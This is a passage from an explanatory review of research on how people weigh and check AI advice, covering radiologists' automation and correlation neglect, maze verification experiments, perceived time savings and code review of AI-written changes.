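On average, seeing the AI's prediction made little difference because gains and losses canceled out. It helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when the AI was uncertain or when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong. A rational agent with correct beliefs would, on average, do at least as well with the prediction as without it, whatever the prediction was. The radiologists' losses therefore show that they were not rational, had incorrect beliefs, or both.

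### How much weight the radiologists gave the AI

To describe the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues used a formula based on odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds with the AI = b × log(L) + d × log odds without the AI

L is the strength of the AI's evidence. If the AI's prediction is four times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent, L is 4. The radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight of b and their own evidence a weight of d. A rational radiologist would set both weights to 1 and adjust L for what they already know. In *automation neglect*, b is smaller than d, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own.

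The estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI's prediction (b) and 0.88 on the radiologist's own assessment (d). Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 30% and then sees a prediction with a likelihood ratio (L) of 4. A rational agent would raise the chance to 63%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise it only to 40%.

Automation neglect can't explain the harm, though. Someone who underweights good evidence still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if d is 1 and underweighting is the person's only mistake, the AI's evidence never makes a decision worse.

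They therefore tested for another mistake, *correlation neglect*, which they call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so their opinions overlap. A radiologist with correlation neglect treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence. The version of the formula that included this mistake fitted the data much better than two versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap.

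### Counting the same evidence twice

The invoice example shows how this can make advice lead to a loss. Suppose half of all invoices are bad, and a blurred letterhead is three times as common on bad invoices as on good ones. The clerk sees a blurred letterhead and correctly puts the chance that the invoice is bad at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI has looked only at the letterhead and also reports 75%.

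The clerk has learned nothing new, so the right answer is still 75%. But a clerk who treats the AI's report as separate evidence multiplies the odds by three again, to 9 to 1, and arrives at 90%.

Now suppose that paying a bad invoice costs 20 euros and holding a good one costs 70, because the supplier stops a delivery. If the chance that the invoice is bad is 75%, paying has an expected cost of 0.75 × 20 = 15 euros and holding has 0.25 × 70 = 17.50, so the clerk should pay. Holding is better only when that chance is above about 78%. The clerk would have paid without the AI but holds the invoice with it, which costs 2.50 euros more on average.

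People who ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own can even adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition and the AI gives a patient a 40% chance of having it. By itself, the prediction is evidence for the condition. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow and put the chance at 60% might have expected the AI to report more than 40% if the shadow were serious. The prediction could then be a reason to lower the estimate, while a radiologist who ignored the overlap would raise it.

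Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the evidence pointed in opposite directions in this way in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI increased the radiologists' average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, where correlation neglect should do no harm, the AI reduced the average error by 9.5 points. In the rest, where the theory makes no firm prediction, the average error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by how often they occurred, these effects almost exactly cancelled out.

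The fitted formula gets the direction of all three effects right but not their size. It predicts a reduction of 1.8 points where the AI reduced the error by 9.5. The weights describe an average radiologist, but individuals varied, and 48% did better with the AI.

### The AI or the radiologist, but seldom both

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case, given how these radiologists behaved. They assumed a radiologist's reading costs $10 and estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed diagnosis. They report the results for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung.

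If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, more cases should go to people, up to 51%, and most of those to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. The AI's predictions helped radiologists mainly when it was confident that nothing was wrong, and in those cases the AI did better alone. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions.

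If the radiologists had been rational, the share of cases best assigned to a radiologist using the AI would have risen steeply once a missed diagnosis cost more than about $100. The recommendation to keep radiologists and the AI apart therefore depends on the radiologists' mistakes and would change if training corrected them. It is also based on a 2019 AI and considers one condition at a time.

The fact-checking experiment led to a similar division of work, but people's overconfidence in their own judgment accounted for most of the loss, and automation neglect for very little. The two faults are hard to tell apart because both leave people too close to their original answer. Agarwal and colleagues checked for overconfidence by correcting each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the condition was present, and their main results held. Overconfidence is therefore a less likely explanation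 for the radiologists' mistakes than for the fact-checkers'.

### Information gained and distortion from overlap

Correlation neglect doesn't always do enough damage to cancel the value of advice. Amin and colleagues model when it does by splitting the effect of assistance in two:

change in accuracy = value of the AI's new information − loss from using it badly

In the model, the person and the AI estimate the same number, and the payoff falls with the square of the error. Each averages a set of clues drawn from a common pool. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each average is but treats the two as independent.

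Suppose the person has 30 clues, plus general knowledge worth another 30. The person already has two-thirds of the AI's clues. The table shows how average squared error changes as the AI gets more clues, with the person's error without the AI set at 100.

| AI's clues | Error of the AI alone | Gain from new information | Loss from double counting | Error of the person with the AI | Who does best |
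|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (8 shared) | 142.9 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 101.9 | The person alone |
| 30 (20 shared) | 100.0 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 96.3 | The person with the AI |
| 36 (24 shared) | 90.9 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 93.8 | The AI alone |

The gain is what a rational agent would get from seeing the AI's average, so a person who used the AI without double counting would do best in every row. With double counting, the weakest AI makes the person's answers slightly worse. The strongest AI still helps, but the person would do better by adopting its answer unchanged.

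More generally, Amin and colleagues show that if fewer than half of the AI's clues overlap with the person's, even a weak AI improves the person's estimates. If more than half overlap, the AI helps only if it is strong enough. In this example, once the overlap passes three-quarters, a person with the AI never outperforms whichever of the two does better alone.

They also argue that overlap depends more on the type of work than on how advanced the AI is. If a better AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, the share of its clues that people already have stays about the same. The overlap would change if the AI gained a new source of clues. For example, an AI that read patients' clinical histories as well as their X-rays would probably share more clues with radiologists.

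The model has not been tested against measured overlap in a real task, and it assumes the person's only mistake is double counting. Unlike the radiologists, this person gives the AI full weight. Automation neglect would reduce the damage from double counting, because people who barely adjust their estimates can't overshoot by much. Correcting the neglect alone could therefore make their estimates worse. The right answer for the clerk with the blurred letterhead is 75%, but the clerk would reach 80% by giving the AI's report the radiologists' weight of 0.26, and 90% by giving it full weight.

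### When people don't know how the AI works

The radiologists had seen a summary of the AI's performance and 50 examples of its predictions. Many people who use AI know much less. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to advice when they know nothing about how the AI produces it. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process.)

The 377 participants each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then reported either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Half knew nothing about the AI. The other half read that it was right about 76% of the time and did better than most people. They also saw its accuracy for people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%).

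Participants left their answer unchanged 78.6% of the time after seeing the AI's advice. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, compared with 76.3% for the AI, when any probability on the correct side of 50% is counted as right. Almost every participant was less accurate than the AI before seeing its advice.

How far people moved their answers depended on how strongly the AI contradicted them. The table compares their average answers after the verdict "More likely Over 21" with those of a rational agent who treats the verdict as independent evidence. The agent multiplies the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.75, because the AI gives this verdict for 82.5% of people over 21 and 30% of those under 21.

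| Probability before the advice | What participants did | Rational agent, if the evidence is independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Rose to 32% | Rises to 7% |
| About 45% | Rose to about 53% | Rises to 69% |
| 65% | Hardly moved | Rises to 84% |

By this comparison, participants changed their judgments too much when the AI flatly contradicted them and too little when they were unsure. They hardly changed their judgments when the AI agreed with them.

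The large moves may have been sensible, because many participants were overconfident at the start. The median participant's squared error was 0.267, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Someone with that record who answers 2.5% has good reason to defer to the AI when its answer is different.

The lack of movement when the AI agreed is harder to defend. Participants and the AI agreed in 62.5% of cases, compared with roughly 56% if their errors had been unrelated. Their evidence evidently overlapped only a little, so agreement should have made participants more confident. Rather than counting shared evidence twice, participants gave too little weight to the evidence the AI added.

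Kovach and colleagues propose that people treat such advice as a condition to satisfy. "More likely over 21" is consistent with any probability of 50% or more, so someone who already says 65% has no reason to change, while someone who says 2.5% moves part of the way to 50%. In the fitted version, that person moves 56% of the way and ends at 29%, close to the observed 32%. This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in people's average responses, compared with 42% for a weighted formula like the one for the radiologists. However, Kovach and colleagues estimated that the weighted formula described about a third of participants better than a more flexible version of their rule did.

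The weighted formula shows automation neglect here, with a weight of 0.51 on the AI's verdict and 0.78 on people's own beliefs. But if most people follow a different rule, those weights only roughly summarise their behaviour.

Telling people the AI's accuracy changed very little. Those who knew nothing about the AI guessed afterwards that it had been right 67% of the time, and those who had read that it was 76% accurate guessed 68%. The two groups revised their answers in much the same way and ended up about equally accurate.

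Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no single rational answer to compare these people's answers with. Even the informed group didn't know how the AI's mistakes related to their own, and almost any revision is rational under some belief about that. Only someone who starts at exactly 0% or 100% has to stay there. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, nobody can call the individual revisions mistakes. But the informed group knew that the AI was right 76% of the time and better than most people. They could have expected to do better by always moving to the AI's side of 50%, so it is fair to say that they used its advice too little.

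### A rational person with one wrong belief

Advice can do harm even when people reason perfectly. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a doctor who follows Bayes' rule exactly but starts with one false belief.

The doctor is choosing between 10 and 20 units of chemotherapy. An AI predicts how long a patient will live, based on the records of 1,000 past patients. It takes into account body weight but not dose, so its predictions reflect whatever doses those patients got. The doctor doesn't know exactly how well the treatment works and uses the prediction to learn more about it.

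In a simplified version of their simulation, a doctor who is certain but wrong about past doses makes a worse decision with the AI's prediction than without it. The doctor must choose between two doses that differ by 10 units. A patient of average weight would live 4 months without treatment, and each unit adds a month. Past patients got 12 units on average, so the AI predicts 16 months. The doctor at first correctly believes that each unit adds a month, but wrongly believes that past patients got 26 units, and so expects a prediction of 30 months. On seeing 16, the doctor concludes that 26 units added only 12 months, which means 10 more units would add only about 4.6. The doctor gives the larger dose only if it should add more than 5 months, so the patient gets the smaller one and loses 10 months of life. Without the AI, the doctor would have given the larger dose.

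The same prediction helps a doctor who has a different false belief. Suppose the doctor knows that past patients got 12 units but thinks each unit adds only 0.3 months. This doctor would expect a prediction of 7.6 months and would have given the smaller dose. A prediction of 16 months shows that the treatment works much better than the doctor thought, so the doctor switches to the larger dose.

This is consistent with Good's result about free evidence, which concerns the payoff an agent expects under its own beliefs. If those beliefs are false, the actual payoff can fall. The agent in Guo and colleagues' benchmark doesn't have this problem because it knows the true odds.

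In the simplified example, the doctor gives the wrong dose only if they think past doses were at least twice their real size. Nyberg and colleagues also simulated only a single prediction and simple linear relationships. Still, their work makes it harder to infer from bad results that people are irrational. The radiologists, too, may have been reasoning correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI works, a possibility Agarwal and colleagues leave open. The remedy would then be better information about the AI, such as which treatments the patients in its training data received. Practice in weighing evidence would not help the doctor in the example, who already weighs it perfectly.

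### Too little weight and too much reliance

In all four experiments where people could follow an AI that was about as accurate as most of them or more accurate, they didn't get the full value of its advice. People relied on the AI too much on the LSAT questions and too little on the hotel reviews. The radiologists and the people judging faces also gave it too little weight.

The findings differ partly because of how good the AI was compared with people. When it is far better, a rational agent follows it in nearly every disagreement, so people have little room to follow it too often. The AI was much better than people at judging hotel reviews and faces. On the LSAT questions, it was about as accurate as they were, so people could follow it too often or too rarely.

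A reliance level counts which answer people finally chose, while the weight b measures how far their probabilities moved. Even a small move can change a decision if it crosses the threshold between two actions, and a large move may change nothing if it doesn't cross it. Fogliato and colleagues' study illustrates the difference, since no fixed cut-off connected participants' probabilities to their yes-or-no answers.

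Someone can give the AI too little weight and rely on it too much in the same case. The clerk who gives the AI's report a weight of 0.26 moves from 75% to 80%. By the formula, that is automation neglect, because independent evidence of that strength would deserve full weight. But the report contained nothing new, so the clerk should have stayed at 75%. Since 80% is above the 78% threshold, the clerk wrongly holds an invoice that they would have paid without the report.

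Correlation neglect is the finding that most needs another test. It explains the radiologists' losses well, but the people judging faces showed no sign of it when the AI agreed with them. The form of the advice may explain the difference. The radiologists saw a probability, which they could combine with their own, while the people judging faces saw only a verdict, and when it matched theirs they could leave their judgment unchanged. An experiment that gave the same people both forms of advice on the same cases could settle whether the form matters.

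If correlation neglect is common, telling people what information the AI used may not be enough to prevent it. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray but still treated its prediction as separate evidence. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, so that less of the advice repeats what they already know.

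## Whether people weigh the cost of checking

Some people accept the AI's answer without checking it. Under the checking rule, this is sensible when checking would take more effort than catching the errors is worth. When the answer is wrong, however, researchers often blame a bias, such as a tendency to trust whatever an AI suggests. If people are skipping checks to save effort, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking gets easier or mistakes have worse consequences, whereas if they defer to the AI out of habit, neither change should make much difference.

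### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran the first direct test of this, in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study (83.5%). Participants first practised with the right answers provided, but nobody told them the AI's accuracy. The researchers measured how often people accepted the AI's wrong suggestions, which random guessing would match 25% of the time.

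The first experiment, with 340 participants, varied the difficulty of the task. Half worked on easy mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), and the other half on hard ones (50 by 50). Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit. Others also saw its route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

Without the route, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Drawing the route led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in hard mazes but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones. If the published estimates are in log odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were about 5.7 times as high without the route, with a 95% range of 2.4 to 16.

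Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the effort saved. Solving an easy maze takes about as little work as following a line through it, while in a hard maze the line saves a lot of searching. But the evidence that the benefit grows with difficulty is weaker than it sounds. The estimate for medium mazes also suggested that the line helped, its range overlapped widely with the one for hard mazes, and no planned comparison tested whether the two differed.

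The second experiment tested a harder explanation by giving 170 new participants the route as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the route drawn, in both medium and hard mazes. They did neither better nor worse than people who saw no route, which counts against the theory that any explanation makes people trust an AI more. However, the researchers recruited this group separately and compared it with participants from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to the two formats.

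The third experiment added 31 people who worked on hard mazes with more obvious errors. For 16 of them, the drawn route stopped at the wall it should not have crossed. For the other 15, it continued beyond the wall in blue, and this group accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Each person in the group saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true acceptance rate could be several per cent. Even so, people evidently don't accept an AI's suggestion once they can see that it is wrong.

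Mistakes in checking could also explain all these results. Someone who tries to check a hard maze may lose their place and agree with the AI by mistake. A drawn route reduces the effort of checking, but it also raises the chance of finding an error (d in the checking rule). People would therefore accept fewer wrong suggestions with the route even if they always tried their best to check.

The fourth experiment avoids this problem because a bonus doesn't make a maze easier. Each of 114 people worked on hard mazes for 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. On the same reading of the estimates, the odds of accepting one were about 2.5 times as high at the lower rate. This is the best evidence in the paper that people choose how hard to check.

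These results don't show that people choose well when to check. Participants in most of the experiments earned $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. A perfect check would raise their chance of a right answer from 80% to 100%. At the lower bonus, that is worth 0.2 cents, or 0.6 seconds of their time. At the higher bonus, it is worth 10 cents, or 30 seconds. Someone who cared only about money should have skipped nearly every check at the lower bonus, and every check in the first three experiments, which paid no bonus. But the drawn route changed people's answers in those three experiments, so many of them must have been checking for other reasons. A few participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

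*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) argues that we must define the best amount of checking before we can judge whether people rely on a machine too much. It gives the example of a factory inspector, for whom searching several hundred chocolate bars for the one an AI might have missed may not be worth the time. The maze experiments show that people adjust their checking in the direction the checking rule predicts, but the experiments don't compare the amount of checking with the best amount.

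In the last experiment, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, worth 5 or 10 cents, and solving it with an added explanation for fewer credits. The offer for solving it with an explanation changed after each of five choices. People would give up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the amounts are rough. Under the published formula for adjusting the offer, someone who chose the explanation every time would end at an offer of 33 credits instead of close to zero, so the method can't measure a value above 67 credits.

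### Later tests of the same idea

Other researchers have since raised the stakes in tasks other than Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and usually found that people then accept somewhat less wrong advice. In the last experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, 853 people answered the questions about film details, and some of them saw the AI's mostly wrong advice without having to ask for it. With 10 cents at stake on each answer, this group's wrong answers fell from 92% to 79%, while right answers rose from 7% to 14% and "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7%.

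People still accepted a lot of wrong advice, but bias isn't the only explanation. The researchers chose details that are hard to find in online text, so looking one up would probably have taken more time than 10 cents was worth.

Johnson's experiment with imaginary creatures is the clearest contrary result, because people with a larger bonus accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. When people's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, those with the smaller bonus were more likely to keep their answer if they took longer. With the larger bonus, the published odds ratios imply that extra time made almost no difference. People with the larger bonus seem to have put in more effort without getting better at spotting errors. The checking rule could explain this, because effort that finds no errors isn't worth making, but the rule also implies that they should have stopped making it.

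Some influences on acceptance, such as a chatbot's tone, have nothing to do with effort or stakes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while getting information from a chatbot, though some used the same chatbot to check its own answers. Participants agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm tone, specifically when its information was wrong. They may have taken the tone as a sign of accuracy, in which case they were weighing effort and stakes, but with a false belief about pA. The effect could just as well be the kind of bias that the effort theory was meant to replace.

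Many people say they check selectively. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, 51% said they did in some situations, and 11% said they never did. One participant listed three things that prompted a check: the impact of a wrong answer, how little they could judge the answer from their own knowledge, and how illogical it seemed. These criteria are close to the checking rule, since they include both V and 1 − pA.

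*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had trouble with unreliable answers, 91.5% reported checking, compared with 80.8% of the rest. People who find errors may start to check more, as the rule recommends, but people who check more also find more errors.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

The difference between the drawn and written routes fits a more general claim by Fok and Weld, that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. They collected 29 results from studies of AI explanations:

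| Could people use the explanation to check the answer? | Did people with the AI do better than either alone? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did so without explanations | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The five successes are the maze experiments, a trivia quiz, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two studies in which people answered multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Most of the failures used explanations that show which features influenced the AI. People may learn from these why the AI gave an answer, but not whether the answer is right.

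Highlighting a passage can make an AI's answer easier to check, but whether it does depends on the question. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. But when an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the whole review to discover that the critic thought the film was terrible. Fok and Weld call such an explanation "plausible but wrong".

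Fok and Weld's table is weaker evidence than its perfect separation of successes from failures suggests. They decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and they knew the results. In some of the failures, the AI was so much better than people that any explanation was unlikely to help them improve on it. The tasks also differed, so the table may reflect which questions have findable answers as much as which explanations are good. For example, no explanation could enable someone to verify today whether a defendant will be re-arrested next year. The maze experiments are better evidence because they changed the explanation and kept the task the same.

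Fok and Weld compare the successful cases to problems in computer science that are hard to solve but easy to check. One is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 20 points has about 3.5 billion possible colourings, and no known method is fast for every large network. But anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. A person may have to explore dozens of dead ends to solve a maze but can check a route just by following it. The comparison is about human effort, since computers solve mazes quickly too.

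It also shows that these checks can confirm a solution but can't show that none exists. A correct colouring proves that the network can be coloured, but if the colouring is faulty, another might still work. Similarly, a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through. The AI may even be "right for the wrong reason", with a correct answer and a bad explanation. Whoever finds the fault then has to solve the problem from scratch.

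How much a one-sided check saves therefore depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose that solving a maze takes 120 seconds and following a route takes 15. If the AI draws a good route 80% of the time, a person who checks first and solves only the failures needs an average of 15 + 0.2 × 120 = 39 seconds. If it draws a good route only 10% of the time, they need 15 + 0.9 × 120 = 123 seconds, slightly more than if they had ignored the AI. Checking first saves time only if

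time to check < pA × time to solve

which in this example means that the AI has to be right more than 12.5% of the time.

Small changes in the question can make checking much harder. If the task is to say which of a maze's three exits is nearest, a route to one exit shows only that people can reach it. Fok and Weld predict that people would do well if the AI drew the shortest route to each exit. But people would have to trust that each route was the shortest, or search the maze again to confirm it.

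### Expecting AI to save more time than it does

A person can follow the checking rule exactly and still rely on AI too much if they are wrong about the costs. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well people estimate these costs. They used 24 simple tasks that each take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or summarising a paragraph. One group of 600 people made predictions about the tasks, and another group of 1,001 did them, either alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o. The study measured effort on a seven-point scale.

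| | Time alone | Time with AI | Effort alone | Effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 97.1 seconds | 41.4 seconds | 2.61 | 1.71 |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 2.36 | 1.74 |

People expected the AI to save them 56 seconds, but it saved 7.5, a saving that could be due to chance. They accurately predicted how long they would take without the AI but badly underestimated how long they would take with it. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with the AI were 10 seconds slower (70.2 seconds against 60.2). Prompting took much of the time, an average of 49 seconds, although people copied 41% of the prompts from the instructions.

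An error of this size could lead people to accept a much less accurate AI than they should. In the accept-or-solve model, people should accept an AI up to c/V less accurate than they are, where c is the extra cost of working alone and V is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one. Suppose someone values their time at 20 cents a minute and a right answer at $1 more than a wrong one. If they think working alone takes 55.7 seconds longer, they will accept an AI up to 19 percentage points less accurate than themselves. If it really takes only 7.5 seconds longer, the margin should be 2.5 points.

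The effort ratings make the choice to use AI look more reasonable. People overestimated how hard the tasks would be without AI, but the AI did make them feel easier, by about 0.6 points. Someone who dislikes mental effort more than waiting could sensibly use it even when it saves no time. In the paper's first experiment, however, 498 participants could choose whether to use the AI, and those who used it reported slightly more effort on average than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99). They may have reserved the AI for the tasks they found hardest.

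Experience with the AI did not correct the mistake. In another experiment, with 592 people, those who had to do the first two tasks with the AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, which were all easy, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone. The AI group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The researchers measured this within the same session, so the effect may have been momentum that would soon wear off.

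The comparison is somewhat biased against the AI. In the experiment behind the table, people in the AI group had to send at least one prompt for every task, even for sums that few would normally ask a chatbot to do. Yu and colleagues also excluded wrong and poor answers, which were about twice as common among people working alone (4.7% against 2.3%), so the times leave out any benefit from greater accuracy. Much of the effort was in asking the question, which the accounts clerk doesn't have to do because the screen already shows a recommendation. The results are good evidence that people misjudge when an AI is worth consulting, but only indirect evidence that they misjudge the effort of checking an answer they already have.

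### How programmers check AI-written code

Programmers often check AI output, and their tools record much of what they do. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2022) studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines of code as they typed. The programmers worked on assigned tasks for up to about 20 minutes, then watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing at each moment.

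The programmers spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. A programmer who counts only the typing that an AI saves, and not the time spent checking and editing, will overestimate the benefit.

The recordings also show a problem with using acceptance to measure reliance. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before fully checking it, intending to look at it later. They might want to see it in colour in the editor, or to wait for the rest of a function before judging the first line. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting. They spent an average of 15.21 seconds checking each deferred suggestion, but only 3.25 seconds of that came before acceptance, so a log of clicks would have made them look far more careless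 than they were.

Those programmers handled a few lines at a time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that, in June 2025, set its developers the goal of doubling their output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests (proposed code changes). The number of pull requests eventually grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

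| Share of proposed changes with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer continued to write comments on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers did not give AI-written code less attention than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. After the company set its goal, the AI-written ones also drew about 9% more comments.

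Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few people who submitted a lot of code.

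The company's figures could equally reflect growing over-reliance or a sensible use of reviewers' time. That time became scarcer, which raises c. Automated reviews may also have caught many of the errors that people used to find, which reduces the benefit of a human check. Both changes make it rational to review less. But if the automated reviews missed the serious errors, the company saved time by letting its software get worse.

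He and colleagues found little sign of damage. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain. Such problems may also take longer to appear than the study lasted.

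To decide whether the skipped reviews were worth doing, the company would have to know how many errors they would have caught and how much those errors cost. Records of who approved what, and how quickly, don't include either number. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour of a programmer's time, worth $50. If a serious defect costs $5,000 on average, reviews pay for themselves when they catch one in more than 1% of changes. If a defect costs $500, they have to catch one in more than 10%.

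A company could use an audit to estimate how often unreviewed changes contain serious defects and how much those defects cost. It could pick 300 changes at random from those that nobody had properly reviewed, have experienced programmers review them, and estimate what each defect would have cost if it had stayed in the product. If the programmers found six serious defects, skipping the reviews would have been the right decision as long as the average defect cost less than $2,500.

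## When better advice leads to less accurate decisions

People who stop checking to save effort can make more mistakes with an AI's advice than they made without it. This fall in accuracy doesn't prove that their reliance is irrational, because a rational agent's payoff includes the effort of investigating as well as accuracy. It is therefore consistent with Good's result that free information cannot lower a rational agent's expected payoff.

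### An investigation that stops being worthwhile

Suppose a right decision pays 10 and a wrong one pays nothing. There are two possible answers, so a guess is right 50% of the time. An investigation costs 3 and gives the right answer 95% of the time. Without an AI, the expected payoffs are

investigate: 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5

guess: 0.50 × 10 = 5

The person should investigate. Now suppose an AI gives free advice that is right 80% of the time. Accepting it has an expected payoff of 0.80 × 10 = 8, compared with 6.5 for investigating, so the person should accept. Accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, but the person's payoff after subtracting effort rises from 6.5 to 8. Investigating would still add 15 percentage points of accuracy, but that gain is worth only 1.5, less than the effort it takes. An employer who bears the losses from mistakes but not the effort may prefer that the person investigate.

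The table shows what happens as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy | Best choice | Accuracy of the final decision | Payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Investigate | 95% | 6.5 |
| 60% | Investigate | 95% | 6.5 |
| 70% | Accept the advice | 70% | 7.0 |
| 80% | Accept the advice | 80% | 8.0 |
| 98% | Accept the advice | 98% | 9.8 |

Improving the AI's accuracy from 60% to 70% lowers decision accuracy by 25 points, and decisions don't become more accurate than they were without AI until the AI's accuracy passes 95%. The last column never falls, as Good's result implies.

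### Buying attention by degrees

The investigation in this example is all or nothing. *Rational inattention*, a theory that began with the economist Christopher Sims, lets people choose how much attention to pay and what to pay it to. The usual version measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability of each state, and the sum is over all states. H is zero when the person is certain and highest when every state is equally likely. The cost of an investigation is a constant, κ, times the average amount by which it reduces H.

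With the same payoffs of 10 and 0 and a price of about 3.4, a person should investigate until they are 95% sure. Going from 50% to 95% costs 1.68. After advice that is right 80% of the time, gaining the remaining 15 percentage points costs 1.03 and is worth 1.5, so the person should still investigate. The advice reduces the effort needed but leaves accuracy at 95%.

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2023) uses this theory to model a person who must choose between two answers after a machine has accurately assessed part of the evidence. In this model, the machine never lowers overall accuracy, but it can lead the person to work harder and make more mistakes of one kind.

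Suppose 40 invoices in 1,000 are bad. At the price above, a clerk who is 96% sure that each invoice is good should pay them all without investigating. An AI then clears 920 invoices with certainty and leaves 80, half of them bad. The clerk now investigates those 80 until 95% sure whether each is good or bad, and on average pays two bad invoices and holds two good ones. Accuracy rises from 96% to 99.6%, but the clerk has more work and holds good invoices for the first time.

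Accuracy can fall in their setting if people can only buy tests of a fixed quality. In an appendix, Boyacı and colleagues consider a test that is right 70% of the time and costs 0.1, when a right decision is worth 1. Someone who starts at 50% should take one test, which makes them 70% accurate. A machine then gives them free and accurate information. One time in six, it settles the question. Otherwise, it raises the chance of one answer to 60%, at which point another test adds no more than it costs. If the person stops there, their accuracy is

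5/6 × 0.60 + 1/6 × 1 = 66.7%

The person is indifferent between stopping and testing at exactly 60%, but accuracy would also fall at 61%, where stopping is strictly better.

Boyacı and colleagues consider a model "not credible" if it predicts that free advice can lead to less accurate decisions. That seems too strong, because this can reasonably happen when investigations come in fixed pieces. A person can stop reading a file halfway, but a clerk can't make half a phone call to a supplier, and a laboratory charges the same for a blood test whatever the doctor already believes.

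### When there are more than two possibilities

Even if people can adjust their attention freely, advice can lead to worse decisions once there are three possible states. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, work out when this happens. In their model, a person sees free AI advice, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, chooses how to investigate, and then acts. The more an investigation reduces uncertainty (measured, for example, by entropy), the more it costs. The person maximises the payoff minus this cost, but Chen and colleagues judge the advice by the *gross payoff*, which leaves the cost out.

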